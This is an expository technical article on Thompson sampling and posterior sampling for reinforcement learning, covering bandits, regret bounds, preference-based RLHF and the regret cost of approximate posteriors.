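# Thompson sampling with approximate posteriors for exploration in reinforcement learning and RLHF

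## Learning while acting, from rewards and from comparisons

Thompson sampling is a method for making a series of choices when the learner must judge which are good mainly from the results of earlier ones. The learner keeps a probability distribution over hypotheses about the world, draws one at random from it, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. William R. Thompson published the idea in 1933 as a way to divide patients between two treatments. Companies now use it for advertising and recommendation. Researchers also apply it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers tune a language model using people's comparisons of its answers.

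Thompson sampling draws from a posterior distribution, which a computer can calculate exactly in small problems. Nobody can do this for a neural network with billions of weights, so practitioners draw from an approximation and accept that they will lose some reward or need more human labels.

### Bandits, episodes and regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The learner chooses among A arms, each with a fixed but unknown mean reward. In each of T rounds, it pulls one arm and sees a noisy reward from that arm only. For example, the arms might be banner ads, with a click as the reward. Each pull yields both a reward and information about the arm, but the arm with the highest estimated reward may not be the most informative one to pull.

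In many problems the actions also change the situation in which the learner acts next. The standard model is the finite-horizon Markov decision process, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define by a set of S states, a set of A actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in one episode. At step h, in state s, the learner takes an action a, collects a reward r<sub>h</sub>(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. After H steps the episode ends and another begins, for K episodes in all. A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and its value is the total reward it earns on average from a starting state:

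$$V_1^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h) \,\Big|\, s_1 = s\Big].$$

A bandit is the special case of a reinforcement learning problem with one state and one step. Longer horizons make exploration harder because the learner does not initially know which states it can reach or how to reach them.

The usual yardstick is regret: the reward lost by learning on the job instead of following the best policy from the outset, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, describe it. If V* is the value of the best policy and π<sup>k</sup> the policy used in episode k, then

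$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V_1^{*}(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\Big).$$

The growth rate of this sum matters most. The total reward in an episode is at most H, so regret can never exceed KH, and a guarantee proportional to K rules out almost nothing. If regret does grow in proportion to K, the average loss per episode never shrinks, which means the learner is failing to learn. The average loss falls towards zero when regret grows like √K. Chen and colleagues also show how to get a single good policy from such a guarantee. If one of the K policies is picked at random, its expected shortfall is the expected regret divided by K, so under √K growth, four times as many episodes halve the shortfall.

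Frequentist regret is the regret on one fixed, unknown problem, and a frequentist guarantee must hold for every problem in the class. Bayesian regret is the average over problems drawn from a prior, the distribution that describes what the learner assumes before it has any data. A frequentist guarantee implies a Bayesian one of the same size, because an average cannot exceed the worst case. The converse is false, because a learner with low Bayesian regret may do terribly on a problem to which the prior gives little weight. However, if the Bayesian regret is R, the problems with regret above 10R have a total prior probability of at most one in ten.

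The two measures can give quite different results for the same method. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulated three-armed bandits, first with success rates fixed at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and then with rates drawn afresh from a uniform prior. Regret on the fixed problem was lower early, when a bad pull lost little reward, and higher later, because arms with such similar success rates take longer to tell apart.

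### Uncertainty that data can remove

Once data arrive, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that this hypothesis gave to the observed result, then rescales everything to sum to one. If p(u) is the prior probability of hypothesis u, and q<sub>u</sub>(y | x) the probability it gives to outcome y after action x, then

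$$P(u \mid x, y) = \frac{p(u)\,q_u(y \mid x)}{\sum_v p(v)\,q_v(y \mid x)}.$$

For an arm that only succeeds or fails, updating the posterior only requires counting outcomes. With a uniform prior on the success probability, the posterior after s successes and f failures is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, which narrows as the counts rise.

The posterior describes uncertainty about the arm's mean reward, which shrinks with more pulls. Individual rewards also vary around that mean, and more data does not reduce this noise. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. After a million tosses of a fair coin, an observer knows the chance of heads to about a thousandth, but the next toss is still just as unpredictable. Only uncertainty about the mean gives a reason to explore, so a method that fails to separate it from noise will explore in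 the wrong places.

### Thompson's rule and the alternatives

Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, started from the idea that even meagre data can help guide an action that cannot wait for more. Two years later, Thompson (1935) restated the resulting rule in *On the Theory of Apportionment*. If P is the probability, given the evidence so far, that treatment 1 is better, a share P of the patients should receive it. The risk of wrongly giving treatment 1 is then P(1 − P), the same as the risk of wrongly giving treatment 2.

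Computing P by hand was tedious, so Thompson built a machine from a cardboard box lid and ball bearings, some of them dulled in copper sulphate. He shuffled the balls, lined them up, and used their order to choose a treatment with the right probability. In two trial runs of 100 imaginary patients each, where the treatments had failure rates of 3/4 and 1/4, the worse treatment went to 3 patients in one run and 4 in the other. With failure rates of 3/4 and 1/2, the difference was harder to detect, and the worse treatment went to 23 and 14 patients.

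The modern form of the rule does what the box did. In each round the learner

1. draws one hypothesis from the posterior,
2. takes the action that is best under that hypothesis, and
3. observes the result and updates the posterior.

Thompson sampling never has to compute P, the posterior probability that an action is best, because an action comes out best in a random posterior draw with exactly that probability. In a Markov decision process, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) draws a model of the whole environment as its hypothesis and keeps it for an episode.

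Suppose a learner's posterior for the mean of the first arm is normal with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, and for the second arm normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. Greedy choice, which takes the arm with the higher estimate, pulls the first. The results carry no information about the second arm, so as long as the first arm's estimate stays above 0.5, greedy choice never tries the second at all. Yet the second arm may well be better. The difference between the means, second minus first, is normal with mean −0.1 and standard deviation √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.316, and it exceeds zero with probability

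$$\Phi(-0.1/0.316) \approx 0.38,$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Thompson sampling therefore pulls the second arm with probability about 0.38. A learner that stayed with the first arm for good would lose about 0.08 per round, averaged over these beliefs, and would go on losing it. That is linear regret.

Even one pull of the second arm changes the chance of pulling it again. Suppose individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 around the arm's mean. If the pull returns 0.4, the posterior for the second arm moves to mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.21, and the chance of pulling it again drops to 0.26. If the pull returns 0.8, the posterior mean rises to 0.65 and the chance rises to 0.58.

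The learner has to draw a plausible mean, not a plausible reward. Confusing the two is a common mistake, which Russo and colleagues correct. In this example, a learner that drew rewards would still choose the worse arm in about 41 percent of rounds after it knew both means exactly, because the noise in its draws would never shrink.

Dithering is a popular alternative that takes little computation. One version, ε-greedy, plays the arm with the best average with probability 1 − ε and a random arm otherwise, as described in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012). With ε = 0.1, it would try the second arm in 5 percent of rounds regardless of the posterior. If ε stays constant, the random pulls never stop, so regret is linear again. Dithering also wastes trials on arms that are very unlikely to be best. Russo and colleagues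 give an example with three arms. The first two have a thousand pulls each and success rates near 0.6 and 0.4, while the third has barely been tried and has an expected rate of 0.4. Dithering divides its random pulls evenly, though the second of these arms has almost no chance of being best. Thompson sampling chooses the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

Optimism handles the same problem without randomness. The learner assigns each arm the highest mean that the data make plausible, then pulls the arm with the highest value. In the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse, an arm with average reward r̄ after N pulls gets the value r̄ + √(2 log(T²/δ)/N), where δ is a small permitted probability of error. The algorithm's regret grows no faster than √(AT), apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better in the worst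 case. In the two-arm example, adding two standard deviations to each arm's estimated mean gives 0.8 and 1.1, so the learner is certain to pull the second arm.

Exploration by optimism works, and its theory was developed before that of Thompson sampling. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, Thompson sampling was long difficult to analyse, until Agrawal and Goyal proved a logarithmic frequentist regret bound for this Bayesian rule in 2012. Thompson sampling is attractive for large models because it requires only a single random draw from the posterior, whereas optimism requires a trustworthy upper limit on the value of every action.

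### Learning from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula that scores how good an answer to an arbitrary question is. People can, however, say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF builds on that. The process starts from a language model that developers have trained on large amounts of text and then on examples of good answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the steps that follow:

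1. The developers take a prompt x, and the model generates two responses to it, y₁ and y₂.
2. A human rater picks the better response. This choice is a preference label.
3. The developers fit a reward model to the labels: a network, usually itself a language model with a new output layer, that gives each response a numerical score r(x, y).
4. They update the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Without the penalty the model may drift towards responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

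In an example from the PRISM dataset, one model answered Jacob Zuma when asked who the president of South Africa is. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer.

In the terms of the earlier sections, the prompt is the state, the response is the action and the language model is the policy. Most analyses treat prompts as independent, which makes RLHF a bandit problem with a context for each round. The main difference is that the learner receives only the outcomes of comparisons, never a reward.

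The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the two. It makes the probability that a rater prefers y₁ depend only on the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so we can infer differences in reward from the labels but not absolute levels. Fitting the reward model means choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula assumes that all raters share one reward function, although real raters have different preferences.

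A reward model may predict a 50 percent chance that a labeler will prefer the first of two responses, either because of noise or because of uncertainty that more labels could remove. In the case of noise, the two responses really are equally good, and further labels on that pair will keep splitting evenly. In the other case, the training data contained nothing similar, and a few labels could settle which response is better. The prediction is the same in both cases, but a posterior over reward functions distinguishes them. In the first case, all plausible reward functions give a chance of 50 percent, and in the second, some give a chance near 10 percent and others near 90.

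Exploration is possible only in online RLHF, where developers alternate between collecting labels and updating the model, so each round's responses can depend on earlier labels. In offline RLHF, they work from a fixed set of comparisons. Online developers commonly draw both responses in a comparison from the current policy, without accounting for the reward model's uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling could instead choose each response using a separate posterior draw.

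The choice of pairs matters because labels are scarce. A computer can generate millions of responses, but a person has to read both responses in a pair to produce one noisy binary label. Some pairs are also more informative than others. In the analysis of Liu and colleagues, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first response, and it grows with how much the two responses differ in the features that determine reward. Other things equal, a label on a pair with p = 0.95 carries about a fifth as much information as a label on an evenly matched pair. The number of labels a method needs to reach a given quality is therefore a natural measure for RLHF, alongside regret.

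### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

The two-arm example was easy because normal beliefs stay normal after an update with normal noise. With Bradley-Terry labels, even one label turns a normal prior into a posterior with no standard formula. This happens even in the simplest reward model, which is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes for each response. Bayes' rule still applies, but its denominator covers every possible setting of the weights. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, so a grid of only ten values per weight would need 10<sup>4096</sup> terms.

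When the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, the posterior can be approximated well because it has a single peak. In practice, developers train the whole network, so the features change too, and the posterior covers billions of weights and has many separate peaks. Chen and colleagues' value-incentivized preference optimization explores without a posterior. It fits the reward model with a bonus for reward functions under which a policy could score highly, which makes it optimistic without explicitly measuring uncertainty. If reward is linear in known features, its regret bound grows like √T but contains a factor exponential in the size of the rewards.

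Thompson sampling in a large network has to draw from an approximate posterior, and its width controls how much the learner explores. If an approximation made both standard deviations in the two-arm example ten times smaller, the learner would try the second arm less than once in a thousand rounds, compared with 38 times in a hundred under the exact posterior. If it made them ten times larger, the learner would choose each arm about half the time.

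## Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning with an exact posterior

In a small Markov decision process, a computer can sample from the exact posterior, so Thompson sampling needs no approximation. Its regret in that case is the standard for judging approximate versions.

### The algorithm

Strens proposed PSRL in 2000 under the name Bayesian Dynamic Programming, mainly as a heuristic. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave it its present name and proved a regret bound for it. The learner starts with a prior over Markov decision processes. In each episode k it

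1. draws one model M<sub>k</sub> from the posterior, given everything observed in earlier episodes,
2. computes a policy π<sup>k</sup> that is optimal for M<sub>k</sub>,
3. follows π<sup>k</sup> for all H steps, recording each state, action, reward and next state, and
4. updates the posterior with these records.

When the states and actions are few enough to list, the draw in line 1 is simple. For each state and action, the learner keeps one count per possible next state. The counts start at small values set by the prior, and each observed transition adds one to the matching count. The counts for a state and action define a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. A draw from it gives a probability for each next state. Suppose there are three possible next states, each count starts at 1, and eight visits lead to these states 6, 2 and 0 times.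 The counts are then 7, 3 and 1, and the drawn probabilities average 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09. Draws vary less as the counts rise.

Line 2 is ordinary planning in a known environment. The learner works backwards from the last step, with V<sub>H+1</sub> = 0:

$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s'), \qquad V_h(s) = \max_a Q_h(s,a).$$

Here r and P are the sampled rewards and transition probabilities, and the policy takes the action with the highest Q<sub>h</sub>. All of PSRL's exploration comes from the draw in line 1, since it adds no novelty bonus or random actions.

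### Why the draw lasts a whole episode

In a bandit the learner draws a new hypothesis in every round, but in reinforcement learning, redrawing the model at every step can be disastrous. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) use an N × N grid to show what exploration requires when actions have delayed consequences. The learner starts in the top left cell. Each step takes it down one row and one column to the left or right, so an episode has N steps. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold treasure (reward 1) or a bomb (reward −1). The learner reaches and opens the chest only by moving right N times in a row, and each of those moves has a reward of −0.01/N. At first it does not know which of its two actions moves it right in any given cell, but it learns this after one move from that cell.

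A learner that picks its actions at random opens the chest with probability 2<sup>−N</sup> per episode, so for N = 50 it needs about 10<sup>15</sup> episodes on average. Dithering does no better, because its greedy choices avoid the penalty for moving right. A purely greedy learner may never find out what is in the chest, since the contents are worth zero on average and reaching them incurs a penalty. Even a learner that seeks information fails if it looks only one step ahead. Once it knows which action is which in the first cell, moving right incurs a penalty and reveals nothing immediately.

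PSRL needs at most about 2N episodes on average, or 100 for N = 50. Half of its draws put treasure in the chest, and the best policy under such a draw is to go right all the way. In those episodes, the learner moves right through every cell whose actions it has already learned, and learns the actions in at least one more cell on the diagonal. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, meaning that the learner takes a series of unrewarding and uninformative steps because of what it can learn at the end.

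This depends on keeping the same draw for the whole episode. Suppose the learner already knows what the actions do in every cell but redraws the contents of the chest at each step. Half of the draws contain a bomb, so the learner moves right with probability one half at each step and opens the chest with probability 2<sup>−N</sup>, like a learner that acts at random.

Russo and colleagues compared the two schemes in simulations on a chain whose only reward lies at one end, N steps from the start. With a prior that matched this structure, a learner that redrew at every step needed on the order of 2<sup>N</sup> episodes, while one that kept its draw for the whole episode needed only one. Under a vaguer prior, the gap was smaller but still grew with the chain's length. Keeping the draw also saves computation, because the learner plans only once per episode.

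Some tasks have no natural episodes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that Strens suggested keeping the policy for about as many steps as the learner needs to plan ahead. Another option is to redraw the policy whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, a rule that Osband, Van Roy and Russo borrowed from an optimistic algorithm. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) treats all such schemes as choices of redrawing times, and notes that redrawing at suitable intervals uses data more efficiently than redrawing at every step.

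### The posterior-sampling identity

Write V<sub>M</sub><sup>π</sup> for the average total reward of policy π in model M, M* for the true model and π* for its best policy. The regret in episode k is

$$\Delta_k = V_{M^*}^{\pi^*} - V_{M^*}^{\pi^k}.$$

This is hard to analyse directly because nobody knows π*. However, PSRL draws M<sub>k</sub> from the posterior distribution of M*. Given the history, the two models therefore have the same distribution, and so do their optimal values. Since π<sup>k</sup> is optimal in M<sub>k</sub>,

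$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{M^*}^{\pi^*} \mid \text{history}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{M_k}^{\pi^k} \mid \text{history}\big],$$

and substituting this into the regret gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k \mid \text{history}] = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{M_k}^{\pi^k} - V_{M^*}^{\pi^k} \mid \text{history}\big].$$

The unknown best policy no longer appears in the expression for expected regret. Expected regret equals the average amount by which the sampled model M<sub>k</sub> overstates the reward of the policy the learner follows. In any single episode, M<sub>k</sub> may be far from the true model M*, and the regret may differ from this overstatement.

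In the two-arm example from the previous section, where the second arm has the lower estimate but the wider posterior, the higher of the two arms' draws averages 0.68, and the arm that Thompson sampling pulls has a true mean of 0.56 on average. By the identity, the expected regret in that round is the difference, 0.12. Greedy choice would have an expected regret of 0.08, so Thompson sampling incurs an extra 0.04 to learn about the second arm.

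With longer episodes, the overstatement splits into one error per step. In the first state the two models may disagree about the immediate reward and about where the action leads. Any further disagreement concerns the states that follow, and the same reasoning applies there. Following the path through the true environment to its end gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k] = \mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[\big(r_{M_k}-r_{M^*}\big)(s_h,a_h) + \big(P_{M_k}-P_{M^*}\big)V_{M_k,h+1}(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

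where PV(s, a) is the average value of the next state under the transition probabilities P. The sum covers only the states and actions on the path actually taken. A mistaken belief about a place that the policy never reaches costs nothing, and a mistake on the path produces the data that will correct it.

### From the identity to a regret bound

The error in an estimate based on n visits is typically proportional to 1/√n. Over n visits to one state-action pair, these errors add up to at most 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n. The learner makes KH visits in K episodes, and the total error is largest when those visits are spread evenly over the SA state-action pairs, which gives 2√(SAKH). Misjudging the next state can reduce later reward by up to H, so the total regret should be of order H√(SAKH), or √(SAH³K).

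The 2013 proof gave a bound larger by a factor of √S. It required the estimated transition probabilities to be accurate for all S possible next states together, and the combined error is about √(S/n). The resulting bound, for any prior, is

$$\text{Bayesian regret} = \tilde{O}\big(S\sqrt{AH^3K}\big),$$

where the tilde means that the expression omits logarithmic factors.

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) removes the extra √S for priors that give each state and action its own independent Dirichlet distribution. The proof uses the fact that transition errors matter only through one number, the average value of the next state. Under a Dirichlet posterior, draws of this number are no more spread out, in a precise sense, than draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about H/√n, however many states there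 are. The resulting bound is √(SAH³K). For a problem with 100 states, it guarantees the same average regret per episode after a hundredth as many episodes as the bound with the extra √S.

Both proofs use confidence sets, ranges of models that are plausible given the data, but PSRL never computes one. Optimistic algorithms must compute them, and for tractability they often set a separate limit for each state and action. They then plan as if every estimate were wrong in the most favourable direction at once, which is far more optimistic than the data warrant. Osband and Van Roy also proved that if a standard optimistic algorithm has a worst-case regret bound, the Bayesian regret of PSRL is at most about twice that bound.

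In simulations, PSRL did much better than that. RiverSwim is a chain of six states in which the learner must swim against a current to reach the large reward. Over 10,000 steps of RiverSwim, split into 20-step episodes, Osband, Van Roy and Russo measured a total regret of 69 for PSRL and 1,260 for UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar guarantee. On random problems with ten states, the regrets were 10,400 for PSRL and 59,200 for UCRL2.

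Osband and Van Roy then ran both algorithms on chains of up to N = 100 states, with episodes of N steps and reward only for going right at every step. PSRL found the best policy in every run. It needed roughly N³ episodes, compared with N⁵ for UCRL2, so doubling the chain multiplied the learning time by about 8 for PSRL and 32 for UCRL2. These were small problems chosen to be hard to explore, and UCRL2 is an optimistic method with particularly loose confidence sets. Still, the N³ growth suggested that the 2016 bound, which implies N⁴, was still too loose. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that the true regret was smaller by a further factor of √H.

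### The best possible rate under any prior

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, September 2026) proves that unmodified PSRL attains the minimax rate, the slowest growth of regret that any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problems. The result holds for every prior, including priors under which an observation in one state changes beliefs about every other state.

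The minimax rate depends on whether rewards and transitions can change from step to step. In a time-homogeneous problem they stay the same, so there are SA sets of transition probabilities to learn, and the minimax rate is H√(SAK). In a time-inhomogeneous problem they can change, so the learner has H times as many quantities to estimate, and the rate rises to √(SAH³K). The 2016 bound has this second form but applies to homogeneous problems, where it is too large by a factor of √H.

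| Proof | Type of problem | Prior | Bayesian regret, without logarithms | Excess over minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2013 | homogeneous | any | S√(AH³K) | √(SH) |
| Osband and Van Roy, 2016 | homogeneous | independent Dirichlet | √(SAH³K) | √H |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | homogeneous | any | H√(SAK) | none |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | time-inhomogeneous | any | √(SAH³K) | none |

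The obstacle in earlier proofs was the product P<sub>k</sub>V<sub>k</sub>, where P<sub>k</sub> is the vector of sampled transition probabilities at the current step and V<sub>k</sub> is the vector of optimal values of the next states in the sampled model. Both come from the same draw. If V<sub>k</sub> were fixed in advance, it would be enough to bound the error in one average. Because V<sub>k</sub> depends on the draw and the data, a standard argument has to cover every possible value function at once, which loosens the bound by a factor of √S.

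Goo and Hong insert p̂, the observed frequencies of the next states, as a common reference. With P* and V* for the true model, they write the transition error as

$$(P_k - P^*)V_k = \underbrace{(P_k - \hat p)V_k}_{\text{sampled model against data}} + \underbrace{(\hat p - P^*)V^*}_{\text{true model against data}} + \underbrace{(\hat p - P^*)(V_k - V^*)}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

When the proof compares the true model with the data, V* is a fixed function, so standard bounds for a single average apply. The sampled model is not fixed, so the proof uses the posterior-sampling identity again. It defines a test that a model passes if its transition probabilities agree with the data when both are weighted by the model's own value function. The true model passes with high probability. Whether a model passes depends only on the model and the history, so by the identity the sampled model passes with the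 same probability.

The error in each of these comparisons is roughly √(v/n), where v is the variance of the next state's value. The sum over all visits is at most √(Σ1/n · Σv). Each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so Σ1/n is about SAH, apart from a logarithm. The variances in an episode sum to about H², apart from terms proportional to the errors themselves, because a learner that has already lost most of its possible reward can lose little more in later steps. Allowing a variance of H² at each of the H steps would give H³ instead. The total over K episodes is therefore √(SAH · H²K), which is the minimax rate.

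Only the mismatch term still costs √S, but it shrinks as learning proceeds. Goo and Hong show that the variance of V<sub>k</sub> − V* over an episode is at most 2H times the sum of the model errors and the regret in that episode. If R is the total regret, the inequality then has the form

$$R \lesssim \sqrt{SAH^3K} + \sqrt{S^2AH^2 \cdot R}.$$

If R ≤ a + √(bR), then R ≤ 2a + b. The extra dependence on S therefore appears in an added term of order S²AH², which grows only logarithmically with K.

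That term can matter in practice because, ignoring constants and logarithms, the minimax term exceeds it only after S³AH episodes. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, that is 100,000 episodes, and before then the theorem's guarantee is weaker than the minimax rate. The result also applies only to Bayesian regret, which is averaged over the prior. Optimistic algorithms and versions of posterior sampling with added optimism had already attained the minimax rate on every fixed problem. Goo and Hong show that a single posterior sample without added optimism is enough for Bayesian regret.

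### What the theorems assume

These proofs all assume that M<sub>k</sub> is an exact draw from the posterior. With any other distribution, the expected optimal values of the sampled and true models need not cancel, and the regret gains a term that more episodes may not remove. Counting transitions allows exact draws under independent Dirichlet priors, but Goo and Hong's theorem also covers priors for which exact sampling may be impractical. For example, an unknown friction coefficient that affects every transition of a robot would correlate all the transition probabilities.

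The proofs also assume that π<sup>k</sup> is exactly optimal for the sampled model. Backward induction finds such a policy when the states fit in a table, but not when the problem is large or continuous.

Finally, the true problem must be a random draw from the learner's prior, since otherwise M* and M<sub>k</sub> do not have the same distribution. Osband, Van Roy and Russo offer a limited guarantee when this fails. If the prior gives a family of problems probability p, the average regret on that family is at most 1/p times the overall Bayesian regret. The average loss per episode therefore still tends to zero, but the bound is loose for early episodes when p is tiny.

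### Q-learning and continuous dynamics

Many practical algorithms don't build a model of the environment. Q-learning directly estimates Q<sub>h</sub>(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s at step h and acting optimally afterwards. After each move, it shifts the estimate towards a target equal to the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025), in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, put a normal distribution around each estimate, with a variance of 64H³/(n + 1) after n visits. At every step, the learner draws one value for each available action and takes the action with the highest draw. They proved a frequentist regret bound of H²√(SAT), where T = KH is the total number of steps, which is a factor of H above the lower bound for any algorithm.

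Their normal distributions are not exact posteriors, because the targets depend on other estimates and are therefore biased. They are also very wide. For H = 20, the standard deviation for an untried action is about 716, although no true value can exceed 20, and it falls to 20 only after about 1,300 visits. Unlike PSRL, the learner does not keep its draws for a whole episode. Instead, its estimates start at H, the highest possible value, and the targets pass the high values of untried actions back to earlier states. In experiments on a chain, the method did better than an optimistic version of Q-learning and two other randomised methods. Those experiments used a simpler target than the version covered by the proof.

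*Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) analyses PSRL for systems whose state is a list of real numbers, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus normal noise. The prior over this function is a Gaussian process, so its values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. If the noise variance is known, the posterior is also a Gaussian process and has an exact formula.

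Flynn and colleagues proved a Bayesian regret bound of order H√(γ<sub>T</sub>T), where γ<sub>T</sub> measures how much information T steps are expected to give about the function. γ<sub>T</sub> replaces the number of states and actions, and it can grow slowly for smooth functions. Noise can in principle push the state arbitrarily far away, which undermined some earlier proofs. They showed that, with high probability, all visited states stay within a region whose radius grows only logarithmically with T. They also assumed less smoothness than an earlier analysis, which required a four-times differentiable prior covariance function. Their proof takes the reward function as known and assumes an oracle that returns the optimal policy for each sampled function.

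## What sampling error does to regret

The regret bounds for PSRL assume that every sampled model is an exact draw from the posterior. When the draws come from an approximation, the effect on regret depends on how large the error is and whether it gives bad actions too much probability or good actions too little.

### Measuring the error

Let P be the exact posterior given the data so far and Q the approximate posterior that the algorithm samples from, with densities p and q. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event:

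$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)| = \tfrac12\int |p-q|.$$

If it is 0.1, an event with posterior probability 0.3 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 under Q.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the densities. It has two directions, depending on which distribution supplies the average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q) = \int p\log\frac{p}{q}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q,P) = \int q\log\frac{q}{p}.$$

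KL(P, Q) is large when Q gives very little probability to hypotheses that are plausible under the posterior P, while KL(Q, P) is large when Q gives substantial probability to hypotheses that the data have nearly ruled out. If Q gives zero probability to a region with posterior probability 0.1 and is otherwise proportional to P, then KL(Q, P) is only log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105, but KL(P, Q) is infinite.

The α-divergence covers both directions in one formula:

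$$D_\alpha(P,Q) = \frac{1-\int p^{\alpha}q^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

It tends to KL(P, Q) as α approaches 1 and to KL(Q, P) as α approaches 0. If P has several peaks and Q must be a single normal distribution, minimising the divergence with a large α spreads Q over all the peaks. With a small α, Q fits the main peak and ignores the rest. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, sort the common methods by the error they control:

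| Method | How it approximates the posterior | Error it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | takes random steps whose long-run distribution is the posterior, or close to it | total variation |
| Variational inference | fits a simple distribution | KL(Q, P), α = 0 |
| Ensemble sampling | keeps a fixed number of randomly perturbed models | KL(Q, P), α = 0 |
| Expectation propagation | fits a simple distribution | KL(P, Q), α = 1 |
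| χ² variational inference | fits a simple distribution | χ² divergence, α = 2 |

Variational inference tends to produce under-dispersed approximations, which are narrower than the exact posterior. Its mean-field version fits a distribution without correlations. If the means of two arms have a posterior correlation of 0.9, the mean-field normal approximation gives each mean a standard deviation 0.44 times the correct one.

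Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), turns a bound on either KL divergence into a bound on total variation. A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore guarantees a total variation of at most 0.1. A bound on total variation does not guarantee a bound on KL divergence. In the example with the missing region, the total variation is 0.1 but KL(P, Q) is infinite.

### An additive bound

Suppose that in episode k, whatever the history, the learner draws its model from a distribution within total variation distance ε<sub>k</sub> of the exact posterior. The proof of PSRL's regret bound relies on exact sampling at two points, and approximate sampling adds an error at each.

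The posterior-sampling identity equates the expected optimal values of the sampled and true models. These values lie between 0 and H, so the approximation changes the average by at most Hε<sub>k</sub>:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k] \le H\varepsilon_k + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{M_k}^{\pi^k} - V_{M^*}^{\pi^k}\big].$$

To bound the remaining difference, the proof uses a confidence set that contains both models with high probability. An exact draw falls outside the set with the same small probability δ as the true model. For an approximate draw this probability may be δ + ε<sub>k</sub>, and a model outside the set can overstate the reward by up to H. That adds another Hε<sub>k</sub>. Over K episodes,

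$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le B_K + 2H\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varepsilon_k,$$

where B<sub>K</sub> is the bound that the same argument gives for exact draws. P is always the posterior for the data that the approximate learner has actually collected, so it does not matter that an exact learner would have collected different data.

For episodes of H = 10 steps, the extra term is as follows:

| Error of draw k | Extra regret after 10,000 episodes | After 40,000 episodes |
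|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 1/√k | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 1/k | 200 | 220 |

The maximum total reward over 10,000 episodes is 100,000. A constant error of 0.1 allows the learner to lose a fifth of that, and the fraction does not fall with more episodes. An error of 1/√k in episode k is too large to be useful in early episodes, but its sum over K episodes is at most 2√K, so the extra regret grows like √K, as the regret of exact PSRL does. By 40,000 episodes, the total extra regret is no more than it would be with a constant error of 0.01, and after that it is less.

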